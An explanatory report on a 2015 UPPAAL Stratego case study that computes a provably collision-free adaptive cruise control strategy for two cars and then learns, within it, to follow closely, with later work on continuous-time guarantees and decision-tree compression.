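# Kim Guldstrand Larsen's case study of safe and optimal adaptive cruise control

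## The problem, the tool and the two-car model

Adaptive cruise control holds a car's speed but slows it to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Its two aims conflict, because the car must never hit the one in front but should not stay so far back that it wastes road space. In 2015, Kim Guldstrand Larsen, Marius Mikučionis and Jakob Haahr Taankvist, three computer scientists at Aalborg University in Denmark, used this problem as a case study for UPPAAL Stratego, a program that computes a controller from a model and a statement of what the controller must achieve. The program first computed which accelerations keep the car from hitting the one in front, whatever that car does. It then learned from simulated driving which of those accelerations to choose to follow closely.

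The model is very small, with two cars, one lane and three possible accelerations. It is worth a close look because the method handles safety and performance separately. An exhaustive computation identifies the safe actions, and a learning algorithm then optimises performance using only those actions.

### A chapter for Ernst-Rüdiger Olderog

The case study, *Safe and Optimal Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), is an 18-page chapter in the volume for a symposium held in Oldenburg on 8 and 9 September 2015 to mark the 60th birthday of Ernst-Rüdiger Olderog. Olderog, a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg, had worked for years on proofs that cars can change lanes without colliding. Larsen and his co-authors praise that work for its clarity and elegance, but they use a different method. They wanted to show that model checking, the automatic search through everything a model can do,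 had become good enough to produce a controller that is both collision-free and optimal. They call adaptive cruise control a small part of the safety problem that Olderog had considered.

*An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres*, a 2011 paper by Hilscher, Linker, Olderog and others, shows how the Oldenburg proofs work. It leaves speeds and braking out of the argument almost entirely. Each car reserves a stretch of lane long enough to cover its braking distance. To change lanes, a car first claims a stretch of the next lane, much as a driver sets the indicator, and checks whether the claim overlaps anything that another car has reserved or claimed. The car may turn the claim into a reservation only if there is no overlap. Safety means that no two reservations ever overlap. Hilscher and colleagues created Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to express such statements, then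 designed the lane-change controllers and proved them safe for any number of cars, both by hand.

The proof is by induction over the steps that traffic can take. A new reservation cannot cause an overlap, because the controller has just checked for one. For steps in which time passes or cars speed up or slow down, the proof assumes that every car already has a distance controller that keeps reservations from overlapping. Hilscher and colleagues describe informally what this controller has to do (accelerate only if there is room, brake if the car ahead slows down) but do not build one. The proof therefore leaves all the physics of the problem to the assumed controller. Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist set out to compute a distance controller.

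Their controller cannot be used unchanged in the motorway proof, though. *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (2018), a later paper in the Oldenburg line of work, points out that the controller is designed for a single lane and two particular cars. On a real motorway, any neighbour may change lanes and become the car in front. Modelling all these neighbours at once makes the number of states explode, so the 2018 paper leaves an adapted version for future work.

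### Timed automata, games and strategies

UPPAAL is a family of tools that began in the 1990s as a joint project of Uppsala and Aalborg. In *A First Introduction to Uppaal*, Vaandrager explains that a user models a system's states, the transitions between them and the timing of those transitions, and the tool simulates and analyses the model.

The models are timed automata, which are diagrams with finitely many locations, edges between them, and one or more clocks that run continuously. Conditions on the clocks determine when the system may take an edge and how long it may stay in a location, and an edge can set a clock back to zero. In *TAPAS*, a lecture given in Vienna, Larsen (2016) gives the example of a train nearing a crossing. The train starts in the location "approaching" with its clock at 0. After 5.2 time units, it is still in that location and the clock is at 5.2. A stop signal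 then moves it to the location "stopped", with the clock unchanged.

In ordinary model checking, a person models both the trains and the controller of the crossing, and the tool checks a requirement such as "never two trains on the crossing at once". In synthesis, the person omits the controller and the tool constructs it. The model becomes a timed game, in which some edges belong to the controller and the rest to an opponent. The tool must determine whether the controller can choose its edges so that the requirement holds however the opponent plays.

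An answer to that question is a strategy, a rule that gives the actions the controller may take in each state. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019), a later paper that uses the same cruise control example, defines a strategy as a function from the current state to a set of allowed actions, and calls it permissive if the set can have several members. Allowing several actions matters here because a strategy with only one action per state would leave nothing to learn.

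UPPAAL Tiga is the member of the family that solves timed games. UPPAAL Stratego joins it to learning, and Ashok and colleagues set out the standard workflow:

1. Start from a model with random events in it and drop the probabilities. Whatever could happen by chance is now a move that the opponent may choose.
2. Have UPPAAL Tiga solve this game for the safety requirement. The result is a permissive safe strategy.
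3. Put that strategy back into the random model, so that the controller can take only the actions it allows.
4. Run reinforcement learning (learning by trial which actions give the lowest cost) on the restricted model.

Dropping the probabilities in the first step doesn't weaken the safety argument. A strategy is safe only if no possible run breaks the requirement, so every event with a probability above zero counts equally, however rare. The learning uses the probabilities again because it aims for a low average cost, for which rare events should count for little.

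A toy example on UPPAAL's site shows what each stage contributes. A traveller has to get from Aalborg to Sydney by bike, car or train. The bike always takes 42 to 45 minutes. The car takes up to 20 minutes if the roads are clear, but it has a 1 in 11 chance of getting stuck, and the trip may then take up to 140. Learning only to minimise travel time produces a strategy that takes the car. The average trip is then 15.4 minutes, but about 6% of trips take longer than an hour. Solving the game for "arrive within 60 minutes" gives a strategy that is never late but averages about 33 minutes. Learning inside that strategy reduces the average to 22.4 minutes, mostly by taking the train while there is still time to fall back on the bike. Guaranteeing arrival within an hour therefore adds about seven minutes to the average trip.

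Larsen divides the two-car problem into three tasks. The first is to find a strategy that prevents any crash, no matter what the car in front does. The second is to find the most permissive such strategy. The third is to find, within it, the strategy that lets the car behind get as far as possible without overtaking.

### The two cars

The controlled car is Ego. The car ahead is Front, and it may do anything the model allows. Ashok and colleagues list the parameters:

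- Each car has three accelerations, −2, 0 and 2 m/s², and can switch between them instantly.
- Speeds run from −10 to 20 m/s, so both cars can reverse at up to 10 m/s.
- Ego's sensor detects Front up to 200 m away. Beyond that Front counts as "far away".
- The distance between the cars should never drop below 5 m.

The solver uses a slightly stricter form of the last condition. On UPPAAL's own page about the example, *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control*, the distance must stay *above* 5 m, so a gap of exactly 5 m counts as a failure.

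With these numbers, Front can brake to a standstill and then reverse towards Ego, which few drivers do on a motorway. This makes it harder for Ego to keep a safe distance. But Front never brakes harder than 2 m/s², which is gentle, and Ego can always brake just as hard.

The cars choose their accelerations once a second. On the tool page, Ego chooses first, without knowing what Front will do. Front then chooses and may try to counter Ego's choice, and both accelerations stay fixed until the second ends. *Uncontrollable edges in Uppaal Stratego* (Soltani, 2023), a user's question about the published model, mentions the same order. The scheduler has a location called EgoNext, in which no time may pass, and its edges lead to one called FrontNext. In the general definition in Ashok and colleagues, however, the environment changes first and the controller responds to what it sees. This report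 uses the tool page's order unless it says otherwise. That order is harder for Ego, since a choice that is safe against every reply is also safe when Ego knows the reply in advance.

### From continuous motion to whole numbers

The physics takes three equations. Write v_E and v_F for the speeds of Ego and Front, a_E and a_F for their accelerations, and d for the distance between them. Then

dv_E/dt = a_E

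dv_F/dt = a_F

dd/dt = v_F − v_E

UPPAAL Tiga does not solve games over equations like these. The model therefore carries a second description of the same motion in whole numbers, which it updates once a second. The update adds each car's acceleration to its speed and then changes the distance by the average of the old and the new relative speed:

new d = old d + (old w + new w) / 2, where w = v_F − v_E

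This gives the exact distance at whole seconds, although the tool page calls it an approximation. Both accelerations are constant during any one second, so the relative speed w changes linearly. The change in distance is the area under that line, which over one second equals the average of the old and new relative speeds. The integer division loses nothing, because each car's acceleration is −2, 0 or 2 m/s², so the relative speed changes by an even number and the sum of its old and new values is even. With accelerations of 1 m/s², the division would sometimes have dropped half a metre.

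In a 20-second UPPAAL simulation, the whole-number values match the continuous ones at every full second. The algebra above is stronger evidence of the match because it covers every run, but it does not cover the moments between full seconds, when the gap between the cars can be smaller than at the full second before or after.

The match also holds only within sensor range. Once the distance exceeds 200 m, the integer update sets it to 201 and keeps it there, while the continuous equation freezes it by setting its rate of change to zero. Neither can bring Front back into range, whatever the speeds, so its return needs a separate edge in the model. Front's automaton has a dedicated location, Faraway, for the time it is out of range.

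Both descriptions are in one model file. For queries that need an exhaustive search, the tool ignores the continuous variables and treats random choices as nondeterministic. For queries that need simulation, it includes the continuous variables and makes those choices at random.

### One second of driving, and the next four

Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s and are 30 m apart. Ego chooses to hold its speed, and Front then chooses to brake. Over the next second, the relative speed goes from 0 to −2 m/s, averaging −1 m/s, so the gap shrinks to 29 m.

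One metre seems harmless, but the loss grows if both cars carry on in the same way:

| Seconds | Front's speed (m/s) | Relative speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | 29 |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | −6 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | −8 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 | 5 |

The gap after n seconds is 30 − n² metres, and at five seconds Ego has broken the limit. At four seconds it was already too late to brake, because Ego was closing at 8 m/s with a gap of 14 m and could slow by only 2 m/s². A safe strategy therefore has to rule out the mistake some seconds before the gap looks alarming.

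The first row of the table also shows the effect of Ego choosing before Front. If Ego could detect Front's braking before choosing, it would brake in the same second and the gap would stay at 30 m. Because Ego chooses first, it ends the second 1 m closer to Front and closing at 2 m/s. If both cars then brake together, the speed difference persists and the gap shrinks by another 2 m each second.

### What happens without a strategy

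Before computing a strategy, UPPAAL runs two queries on the model. The first checks whether the distance always stays above 5 m. An exhaustive search returns false, as the table suggests.

The second is how likely Ego is to reach a distance of 5 m or less within 100 seconds if it picks its accelerations at random. The tool estimates this probability from many simulated runs, a method called statistical model checking. The estimate is between 85% and 86%, at 95% confidence, and the danger is greatest early in the run.

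Because the 85% estimate is for a random driver, it does not show how the computed controller would compare with a competent one written by hand. It does show that the model's parameters are not generous enough to keep the car safe however it is driven. Front also chooses at random in these runs, so 85% is not the worst case; a Front that tried to cause a collision would succeed more often. Even if the estimate had been 1%, or no simulated run had come within 5 m, the exhaustive search could still have returned false, because only that search covers everything Front might do.

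## How the collision-free strategy is computed and what it guarantees

The exhaustive search returned false because some ways of driving Ego bring it within 5 m of Front. Some other way of driving might never do so, and Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist had the tool look for one with a single line:

`strategy safe = control: A[] dist > 5`

`A[]` means "at every point of every run", and `dist > 5` is the condition on the gap. The query that failed was the same but without `control`, which makes the tool search for a strategy that keeps the condition true whatever Front does. On the two-car model, the tool finds such a strategy and stores it under the name `safe`.

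### Solving the game by elimination

A state of the game is, in essence, the two speeds and the gap at the start of a second. The solution is easiest to understand as a process of elimination:

1. Remove every state with a gap of 5 m or less.
2. Remove any state in which, whatever acceleration Ego picks, Front has a reply that leads to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.
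4. In each remaining state, allow every acceleration that keeps Ego among the remaining states whatever Front replies.

The process must end, because there are finitely many whole-number speeds and gaps. Suppose Front is reversing at its top speed of 10 m/s, and Ego is reversing too, but more slowly. Ego's best choice is to brake, which here means reversing faster. Even so, the first three passes of step 2 remove these states:

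| Pass | Ego's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | One second later, if Ego brakes and Front keeps reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 6 | Gap of 5 m, which breaks the limit |
| 2 | −6 | 9 | Ego at −8 m/s with a gap of 6 m, removed in pass 1 |
| 3 | −4 | 14 | Ego at −6 m/s with a gap of 9 m, removed in pass 2 |

Each pass looks one second further ahead. The state in the last row is lost three seconds before the gap reaches 5 m.

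Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, give the general definition. In the terms of the cruise control model, the safe set W is the largest set of states that satisfies

W = {states with a gap above 5 m in which Ego has an action such that every reply by Front leads back into W}

The word "largest" is needed because the empty set satisfies the equation too. Elimination finds the largest set because it starts with every state and removes only those that cannot belong.

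Step 4 makes the strategy permissive. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, a page of the tool's documentation, describes the result as a union of all the strategies that keep the condition true. Ego can safely switch between those strategies every second because each allowed action leads to a state that also has an allowed action. Such switching would not work for a goal such as "arrive eventually", because a driver who kept switching between good routes might never arrive. The safe strategy has no such goal, and it lets Ego stay far behind Front forever.

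UPPAAL Tiga uses an algorithm that explores the game while solving it, so it may finish long before visiting every state. Cassez, David and colleagues describe the algorithm in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*.

### The worst that Front can do

This game is simple enough to check by hand, because one plan for Front is always the worst for Ego. Front brakes until it is reversing at 10 m/s and then stays at that speed. This gives Front the lowest possible speed at every moment, so it is always as far back as it could be. For the same reason, Ego's best defence is to brake all the way. An acceleration is therefore safe if the gap stays above 5 m when Ego uses it for one second while Front brakes, and both cars then brake.

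Suppose both cars start at 10 m/s. Front takes 10 seconds to go from 10 to −10 m/s, and by then it is back where it started.

- If Ego brakes at once, it copies Front exactly and the gap does not change.
- If Ego holds its speed for one second, it moves 10 m forward. Its braking then takes 10 seconds and brings it back to that same point. Front has reversed 10 m in the extra second, so the gap has shrunk by 20 m.
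- If Ego accelerates for one second, it moves 11 m and reaches 12 m/s. Braking from there to −10 m/s takes 11 seconds and carries it another 11 m. Front has had two extra seconds to reverse, which is 20 m, so the gap has shrunk by 42 m.

With a gap of 30 m, accelerating would therefore end in a crash, while holding speed would leave a gap of 10 m and braking would leave the full 30 m. The strategy forbids accelerating and allows the other two. At this speed, the smallest gaps at which Ego may take each action, in whole metres, are 6 m for braking, 26 m for holding speed and 48 m for accelerating.

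The earlier second-by-second table started from this state, and the safe strategy would allow only the first of its five seconds. After that second, the gap is 29 m, and holding speed for another second could use up 39 m, so Ego has to brake.

A general formula follows from splitting the manoeuvre into two stages. Suppose Ego is faster than Front by r, and both brake. Until Front reaches −10 m/s, which takes (v_F + 10)/2 seconds, the difference in speed stays at r, so the gap shrinks by r(v_F + 10)/2. Ego then needs another r/2 seconds to get down to −10 m/s itself. During that time the difference falls steadily from r to 0, averaging r/2, which costs a further r²/4. Altogether:

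distance lost = r(v_F + 10)/2 + r²/4

If Ego is faster than Front, the state is safe exactly when the gap exceeds this loss by more than 5 m. Otherwise, any gap above 5 m is safe.

Ashok and colleagues put the same reasoning into a short C program. It calculates the final gap if Ego accelerates for a second and Front then follows its worst plan for Ego. If more than 5 m would remain, Ego accelerates. Otherwise the program runs the same test for holding speed, and Ego brakes if that fails too. So an engineer could have written this controller without a game solver. The solver's advantage is that it works without anyone noticing that Front has a single worst plan, and a more complicated model may not have one.

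### The curve of smallest safe distances

UPPAAL's page on the example plots the smallest gap that can occur under the safe strategy at each relative speed, with a separate exhaustive query for each point. When Ego is closing on Front, the curve is quadratic. The page does not derive it, but the formula above explains the shape. For a given r, the loss is smallest when Front is already at −10 m/s, because the first term is then zero. The boundary is therefore

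5 + r²/4

At a closing speed of 10 m/s the gap has to be more than 30 m, and at 20 m/s more than 105 m.

The plotted distances are minimums over all the speeds the cars might have, so they are far too small to use as safe following distances in ordinary forward driving. If Front is doing 10 m/s and Ego 20 m/s, the closing speed is again 10 m/s, but Front can still brake for 10 seconds. The loss is 100 + 25 m, so Ego needs more than 130 m.

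The page calls the other half of the curve, where Front is pulling away, "a bit more complicated". Safety alone would allow any gap above 5 m there. The curve is probably more complicated because the query covers only situations the cars can reach. Front cannot be pulling away quickly while it is still very close, because the speed difference takes time to build. The relative speed can rise by at most 4 m/s each second, so from equal speeds the gap grows by about w²/8 before Front is faster by w.

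*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) plots which actions are safe when Ego is standing still. Ego must reverse if Front is close or is reversing fast. If Front is a little further away, Ego may stand still but not accelerate. According to the braking calculation, when Front is reversing at 10 m/s, Ego must reverse at distances of 31 to 40 m and may only stand still or reverse at 41 to 52 m. Below 31 m, the crash can't be avoided. The 2023 strategy comes from sampled simulations and has only statistical support, whereas the 2015 strategy comes from solving the game exhaustively.

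### Between whole seconds

That exhaustive solution covers the gap only at whole seconds. Ashok and colleagues describe the original model as "only safe at time points where an action is possible". Larsen and his two original co-authors, joined by Adrien Le Coënt, call the 2015 strategy "non guaranteed" in *Guaranteed Control Synthesis for Continuous Systems in Uppaal Tiga* (2019), which they presented in October 2018.

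The published parameters are enough to work out how much this matters. If w is the relative speed at the start of a second and a is Front's acceleration minus Ego's, the gap after t seconds is

d + wt + at²/2

The gap can fall below both whole-second readings only if the cars are closing at the start of the second and separating by the end. The deepest such dip is 0.5 m, which occurs when w is −2 m/s and Front accelerates while Ego brakes, so that a is 4 m/s². The gap is then d at both ends of the second and d − 0.5 m halfway through.

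Readings are whole numbers and the strategy keeps them above 5, so each is at least 6 m and the real gap never falls below 5.5 m, which is still above the limit. In the example just given, the gap falls only to 6.5 m. Front might have kept reversing instead of accelerating, so the strategy lets Ego close at 2 m/s only when the gap is at least 7 m.

With these parameters, the 2015 strategy is safe at every moment, although analysing the game proves this only for whole seconds. The argument for the moments in between depends on the whole-number readings being exact, as they are here. In a model that rounds its distances, errors could build up from one second to the next, and a half-metre allowance would not be enough to prove safety.

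### Two ways to close the gap in the proof

The 2018 method replaces each uncertain quantity with a lower and an upper bound. Ashok and colleagues explain that if the true values lie between the bounds at the start of a period, they must lie between the newly computed bounds throughout it. The method rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up to whole numbers, so that UPPAAL Tiga can still solve the game. If the lower bound on the gap stays above the limit, so does the real gap, including between decisions.

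Larsen and his co-authors compute the bounds with Euler's method, which assumes that each quantity keeps changing at its current rate throughout a time step. This introduces an error. Suppose both cars have the same speed, Front starts to brake and Ego does not. A single one-second Euler step predicts no change in the gap, because the relative speed is zero at the start, but the gap shrinks by 1 m. They therefore surround the prediction with a ball that is certain to contain the true state. Dividing the second into k smaller steps reduces the error to 1/k m in this example and allows a smaller ball.

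The stronger guarantee makes the strategy larger. In the comparison by Ashok and colleagues, the number of variables rises from five to seven, and the optimised strategy that UPPAAL Stratego writes out grows from about 1.8 million entries to 5.9 million. In both versions, only a little over 300,000 entries involve a real choice.

A ball has the same radius in every direction, so uncertainty about one quantity spreads to all the others. Here, uncertainty about the gap spreads to the speeds, which are exact in the model. *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using the exact solution of the equations, for systems that have one. The method bounds each quantity separately. It computes the values at the end of the period, finds any high or low point in between by setting the derivative to zero,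 and rounds outwards.

For the two cars, only the gap can have a turning point within a second, and it can have at most one. The lowest value is

d − (v_E − v_F)² / (2(a_F − a_E))

With a closing speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration difference of 4 m/s², this again gives the half-metre dip. The paper's formula for the distance over time misprints v_F − v_E as v_F + v_E, and the derivative repeats the plus sign, but the expression for the minimum distance is correct.

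Goorden and colleagues obtained the tightest bounds that whole numbers allow. Euler bounds computed in five steps per second were looser, and Euler's method needed about 60 steps to come close. Even so, the smallest distances under the two resulting strategies were similar. With either method, the computation was heavy enough that they had to run it on a server with 100 GB of memory. The new method was needed more in their other case study, a pond that holds back storm water, where the Euler bounds grew so fast that they were useless.

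### What has to be true of the cars

Both repairs prove the strategy safe at every moment under the model's equations. Neither makes the model more realistic, and the guarantee would hold for a real car only under several conditions. The braking calculation shows how much the guarantee depends on some of them.

- Ego senses Front exactly. With both cars at 10 m/s, Ego may hold its speed at 26 m but not at 25 m, so an error of one metre can turn a forbidden action into an allowed one.
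- Acceleration changes instantly. If the brakes took a second to respond, Ego would in effect hold its speed for that second. At 10 m/s this could cost 20 m, and the smallest safe gap would rise from 6 to 26 m.
- Front brakes no harder than Ego. If Front could brake at 4 m/s² and Ego still only at 2, then from 10 m/s the gap could shrink by 50 m even if Ego braked immediately.
- No other car cuts in. A car that moves into the lane can create a gap that the strategy would never have allowed. Some verified controllers do cover this case, such as the one by Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek, in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*.
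- Nothing is behind Ego. Its last resort is to brake to a standstill and then reverse at up to 10 m/s, which would be dangerous with another car following.
- Ego can reverse. If only Front could, it could back into a stationary Ego and no strategy would be safe.

Letting both cars reverse also makes the strategy more cautious than motorway driving requires. If neither could reverse, the worst case would end with both cars stopped. At 10 m/s, accelerating for a second would then shrink the gap by at most 22 m instead of 42 m, so Ego could safely accelerate at a gap of 30 m.

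Ego must also be able to avoid a Front that has just come into sensor range. If Ego is driving at 20 m/s and Front is reversing at 10 m/s, the formula gives a loss of 225 m, but the sensor reaches only 200 m, so a Front that came into range at that speed would be impossible to avoid. Since the solver found a winning strategy, either the model does not let Front return like that or the strategy keeps Ego slower while the sensor detects no car ahead, and only the slower driving would help on a real road.

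## Learning to follow closely within the safe strategy

A car can satisfy the safety condition without moving forward. According to UPPAAL's page on the example, Ego may "stay home or even drive backwards" under the safe strategy. When the strategy allows several accelerations, it does not rank them. Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist used reinforcement learning to choose among them, which required a quantity to minimise.

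### The cost and the query

The cost, D, is the distance between the cars added up over the whole run:

D = ∫ d(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 100 seconds

If Ego stays exactly 30 m behind Front for 100 seconds, D is 3,000. Front picks its accelerations at random whatever Ego does, so a small D also means Ego has made good progress. Once Front is out of sensor range, the modelled distance stays fixed, so D grows no faster if Ego falls further behind.

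One line starts the learning:

`strategy safeFast = minE (D) [<=100]: <> time >= 100 under safe`

The first part, `minE (D)`, is the instruction to minimize the expected value of D, meaning its average over random runs. David, Jensen and colleagues explain in *Uppaal Stratego* (2015), their introduction to the tool, that the bound `[<=100]` limits the length of the simulated runs. The next part is a goal that each run should reach. In a scheduling problem the goal might be to finish every job, but here it is only that 100 seconds have passed, which happens in every run. Finally, `under safe` restricts Ego to the actions that the safe strategy allows.

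Without that restriction, the query would reward crashing. The published equations don't stop the distance from going below zero, so Ego could keep lowering D by driving through Front and pulling away ahead of it.

### How the tool learned in 2015, and how it learns now

The learning method came from David, Jensen and colleagues, in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (2014). Applied to the two cars, it works like this:

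1. Start with a driver who picks at random, with equal probability, among the actions that the safe strategy allows.
2. Simulate a batch of runs. The 2014 experiments used 2,000 at a time.
3. Keep the runs with the lowest cost and discard the others.
4. Look at which actions the kept runs took in which states, and make those actions more probable there. The safe strategy still rules out everything it ruled out before.
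5. Turn the result into a fixed rule that always takes the most probable action, and estimate its cost from fresh runs.
6. Save the rule if it is the best so far, and repeat. After several rounds without improvement, go back to the random driver, in case the search has got stuck.

Step 4 requires a compact way to store probabilities for a continuous range of states, and the 2014 paper describes three. The first records the average and spread of the states in which good runs took each action, and favours the action whose states are nearest to the current state. The second fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of an action as a smooth function of the state. The third divides the states into boxes and gives each box its own weights.

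David and colleagues tested the method on a small problem for which they could work out the lowest possible expected cost, 204. The three versions of the method reached estimated costs of 203.7, 205.2 and 206.3. The first is below the true minimum because simulated averages have sampling error. For larger problems, they had no way to estimate how far a learned strategy was from the best one, and they expected finding one to be very hard.

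Step 3 turned out to be a weakness because its filter keeps low-cost runs whether Ego drove well or Front happened to behave conveniently. In *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*, Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues (2019) blame this optimistic bias for cases in which the old method failed to converge. In a task that involved keeping three balls bouncing, its median cost after 10,000 training runs was 9,283, compared with 128 for one of the replacements. In a highway task, the old method did best with 100 runs and got worse with more.

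That replacement is Q-learning. It estimates, for each action in each region of the state space, the total cost still to come. After every simulated step, it moves the estimate towards

cost of the step + lowest estimate among the actions available next

Q-learning uses all the runs, including the bad ones. At first the whole state space is a single region, and the tool splits a region when the costs on its two sides differ enough. Jaeger and colleagues also added M-learning, which first estimates the probability and cost of each transition, then calculates the Q-values from those estimates. *Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) still describes UPPAAL Stratego as using Q-learning with regions that it refines during learning.

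Jaeger and colleagues did not rerun the cruise control example, so their results don't show that the 2015 strategy was poor. There is reason to think it escaped the problem, because there was very little to learn.

### What the learner ignored

The 2015 model contains a special location, `__RESET__`, that specifies which variables the learner ignores. In this example, the learner ignores all of them, including both speeds and the distance. It uses only the locations of the automata, such as the one showing that Front is out of sensor range.

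The learned preference takes no account of distance, but Ego's driving still depends on it, because the safe strategy uses the speeds and the distance to determine which actions are allowed before the preference applies. Suppose the learner has found that accelerating is best, holding speed second best and braking worst. At 10 m/s with a gap of 30 m, the safe strategy forbids accelerating, so Ego holds its speed. With a gap of 20 m, it forbids holding speed too, so Ego brakes.

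Ignoring variables can therefore make Ego slower or leave it further back, but it cannot make Ego unsafe, because the learned strategy chooses only among safe actions. David and colleagues explain that the 2015 version of the tool could exhaustively check only strategies from the game solver, not learned ones, so its users had to rely on this argument.

In the current query language, the user lists the observable expressions in the query. According to UPPAAL's manual, a shorter list can make learning much faster and the strategy simpler, but the result may never converge to the optimum.

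### From 138 metres to 24

UPPAAL compares random driving within the safe strategy with driving under the learned one:

| | Safe, choosing at random | Safe and learned |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 138 m | 24 m |
| Relative speed (Front minus Ego) | −22 to 30 m/s | −4 to 4 m/s |

The first row gives the distance at 100 seconds, averaged over many runs and not over time. The 138 m average is probably an underestimate, since runs in which Ego lost Front count as just over 200 m. Under the learned strategy, distances rarely exceed 70 m. The narrow range of relative speeds means that Ego corrects quickly, because one second in which one car accelerates and the other brakes changes the relative speed by 4 m/s.

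All these figures come from simulation. More runs might well produce a relative speed outside the range from −4 to 4, but they would never produce a crash.

The braking calculation gives some idea of how good 24 m is. When both cars are driving at v m/s and Ego holds its speed for a second, the gap can end up v + 10 metres shorter, so Ego needs a gap of at least v + 16 metres to match Front's speed. That is 6 m when both are reversing at full speed, 16 m at a standstill and 36 m at 20 m/s. If Front spent equal time at every speed, the average would be 21 m. The learned strategy is not far above that, and the safety condition requires most of the distance that remains between the cars.

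### What "optimal" means here

The chapter's title describes the controller as safe and optimal. Safety holds against every Front that the model allows, including one trying to cause a crash. "Optimal" means only that a learning algorithm found a low average cost against a Front that chooses at random, and David and colleagues use the more careful term "near-optimal".

The second claim depends heavily on how Front behaves. If Front cruised steadily at 20 m/s, Ego would have to stay at least 36 m back while matching its speed, so the average of 24 m is a poor guide to motorway driving. The claim also depends on the choice of D as the cost. D does not include fuel or comfort, so it would not penalise a strategy for switching between full acceleration and full braking every second.

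Learning can miss the optimum even for the objective it is given. In another case study, on heating two rooms, Ashok and colleagues removed some of the safe actions before learning, and the estimated cost fell from 2,096 to 1,989. Removing actions cannot improve the best possible strategy, so unless the difference is sampling error, the first round of learning had missed a better strategy. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the smaller search space made learning easier. *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports similar gaps in a different model. It compares a learned strategy with two others calculated from upper and lower bounds on the cost. In some regions, the learned strategy chose the opposite action to both.

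### From six million entries to 25 nodes

UPPAAL Stratego writes out the optimised strategy for the two cars as a list of 5,931,154 entries, which is too long to read and awkward to load onto a small computer in a car. In a 2019 study, Ashok and colleagues converted the list into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the distance at most 40 m?" that ends in an action. The tree makes it possible to see what the learner had found.

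An ordinary tree-learning program splits states using the test that best separates those with different actions, then repeats this within each group. It normally stops early and assigns the most common action to each leaf, the group of states at the end of a path. That would be dangerous in a safety controller. If nine states in a leaf allow accelerating and the tenth does not, the controller would allow it in all ten and could crash in the tenth. Ashok and colleagues therefore kept splitting until all the states in a leaf allowed the same actions. The resulting tree has 2,713 nodes and represents the strategy exactly. Binary decision diagrams, the usual compact format in verification, needed between 3,470 and 4,742 nodes, depending on the initial order of the variables.

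To get smaller trees, they went back to the permissive safe strategy, which has actions to spare. They stopped splitting groups below a minimum size, merged neighbouring leaves, or did both, and always kept only the actions that were safe in every state of a leaf. If one leaf allows only braking and its neighbour allows braking or holding speed, the merged leaf allows only braking. They then ran the learning again inside this stricter strategy and turned the result into an exact tree. Every tree in the table is safe:

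| Minimum group size for a split | Rounds of merging | Nodes | Expected D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,929 | 3,030 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,249 | 4,210 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,131 | 14,039 |

The second row is a reasonable trade-off, with 29% fewer nodes for 15% more distance. The last row is a very bad one, with 118 fewer nodes but more than triple the distance. If these runs lasted 100 seconds, as in the 2015 query, a D of 14,039 is an average distance of 140 m, about as bad as choosing at random among the safe actions. The merging presumably removed an action that Ego needed to keep up.

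Ashok and colleagues then built a tree by hand with only 25 nodes. They replaced conditions on single variables with conditions based on the physics of the cars, such as how long Front would need to reach its lowest speed if it started braking now. The tree expresses the same strategy as their C program, which is to take the strongest acceleration that passes the worst-case braking test. The automatic tree is a hundred times larger, mainly because the boundary between safe and unsafe is a curved surface in speeds and distance. Each condition in that tree compares one variable with one number, so the tree can only approximate the surface in small steps.

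So there was not much left to learn once the game solver had found the safe actions. The remaining rule was to go as fast as allowed, which is easy to guess from the cost function. This also explains how the 2015 learner could ignore every speed and distance and still do well. Ashok and colleagues call the hand-written program optimal but report no measured cost for it, and it may not be exactly the best strategy. A car that stayed slightly farther back but had some extra speed could sometimes do better if Front then accelerated.

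The example therefore shows well how to combine learning with a safety proof, but it only weakly tests the learning itself. Other problems vary in how much they test it. In a case study with two water tanks, the tree shrank to one node, so the best strategy was always to do the same thing. The two-room heating strategy needed 487 nodes. The hand-built tree also suggested a way to improve the automatic ones, and *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) lets users supply such domain knowledge to the tree-learning program.

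### The price of the continuous-time guarantee

In the same study, Ego keeps a larger distance when its strategy is also proved safe between decisions. Without pruning, the expected D is 1,855 for the strategy proved safe only at whole seconds and 2,627, or 42% more, for the one that uses the Euler method. Over 100 seconds, that would mean an average distance of about 26 m instead of 19 m.

The extra distance does not prevent any crashes, since with these parameters the strategy that follows more closely is already safe between whole seconds. The gap is seven or eight metres longer because the general method used to prove this safety does not take advantage of the simple motion of the two cars.

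## How the example has been presented, reused and compared

In 2017, Larsen presented the two cars at the Vision Day of DiCyPS, a Danish innovation centre for data-intensive cyber-physical systems. The slides, *Future Mobility & Machine Learning* by Larsen, Taankvist and colleagues (2017), reduce Larsen's three tasks to two questions: how to ensure that no crash ever occurs, and which sub-strategy then takes Ego furthest. They omit the search for the most permissive safe strategy, which matters because a stricter strategy would leave fewer choices to optimise over.

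Larsen and colleagues also list challenges facing self-driving cars, including sensing the surroundings, unexpected encounters and cybersecurity, none of which the two-car game addresses.

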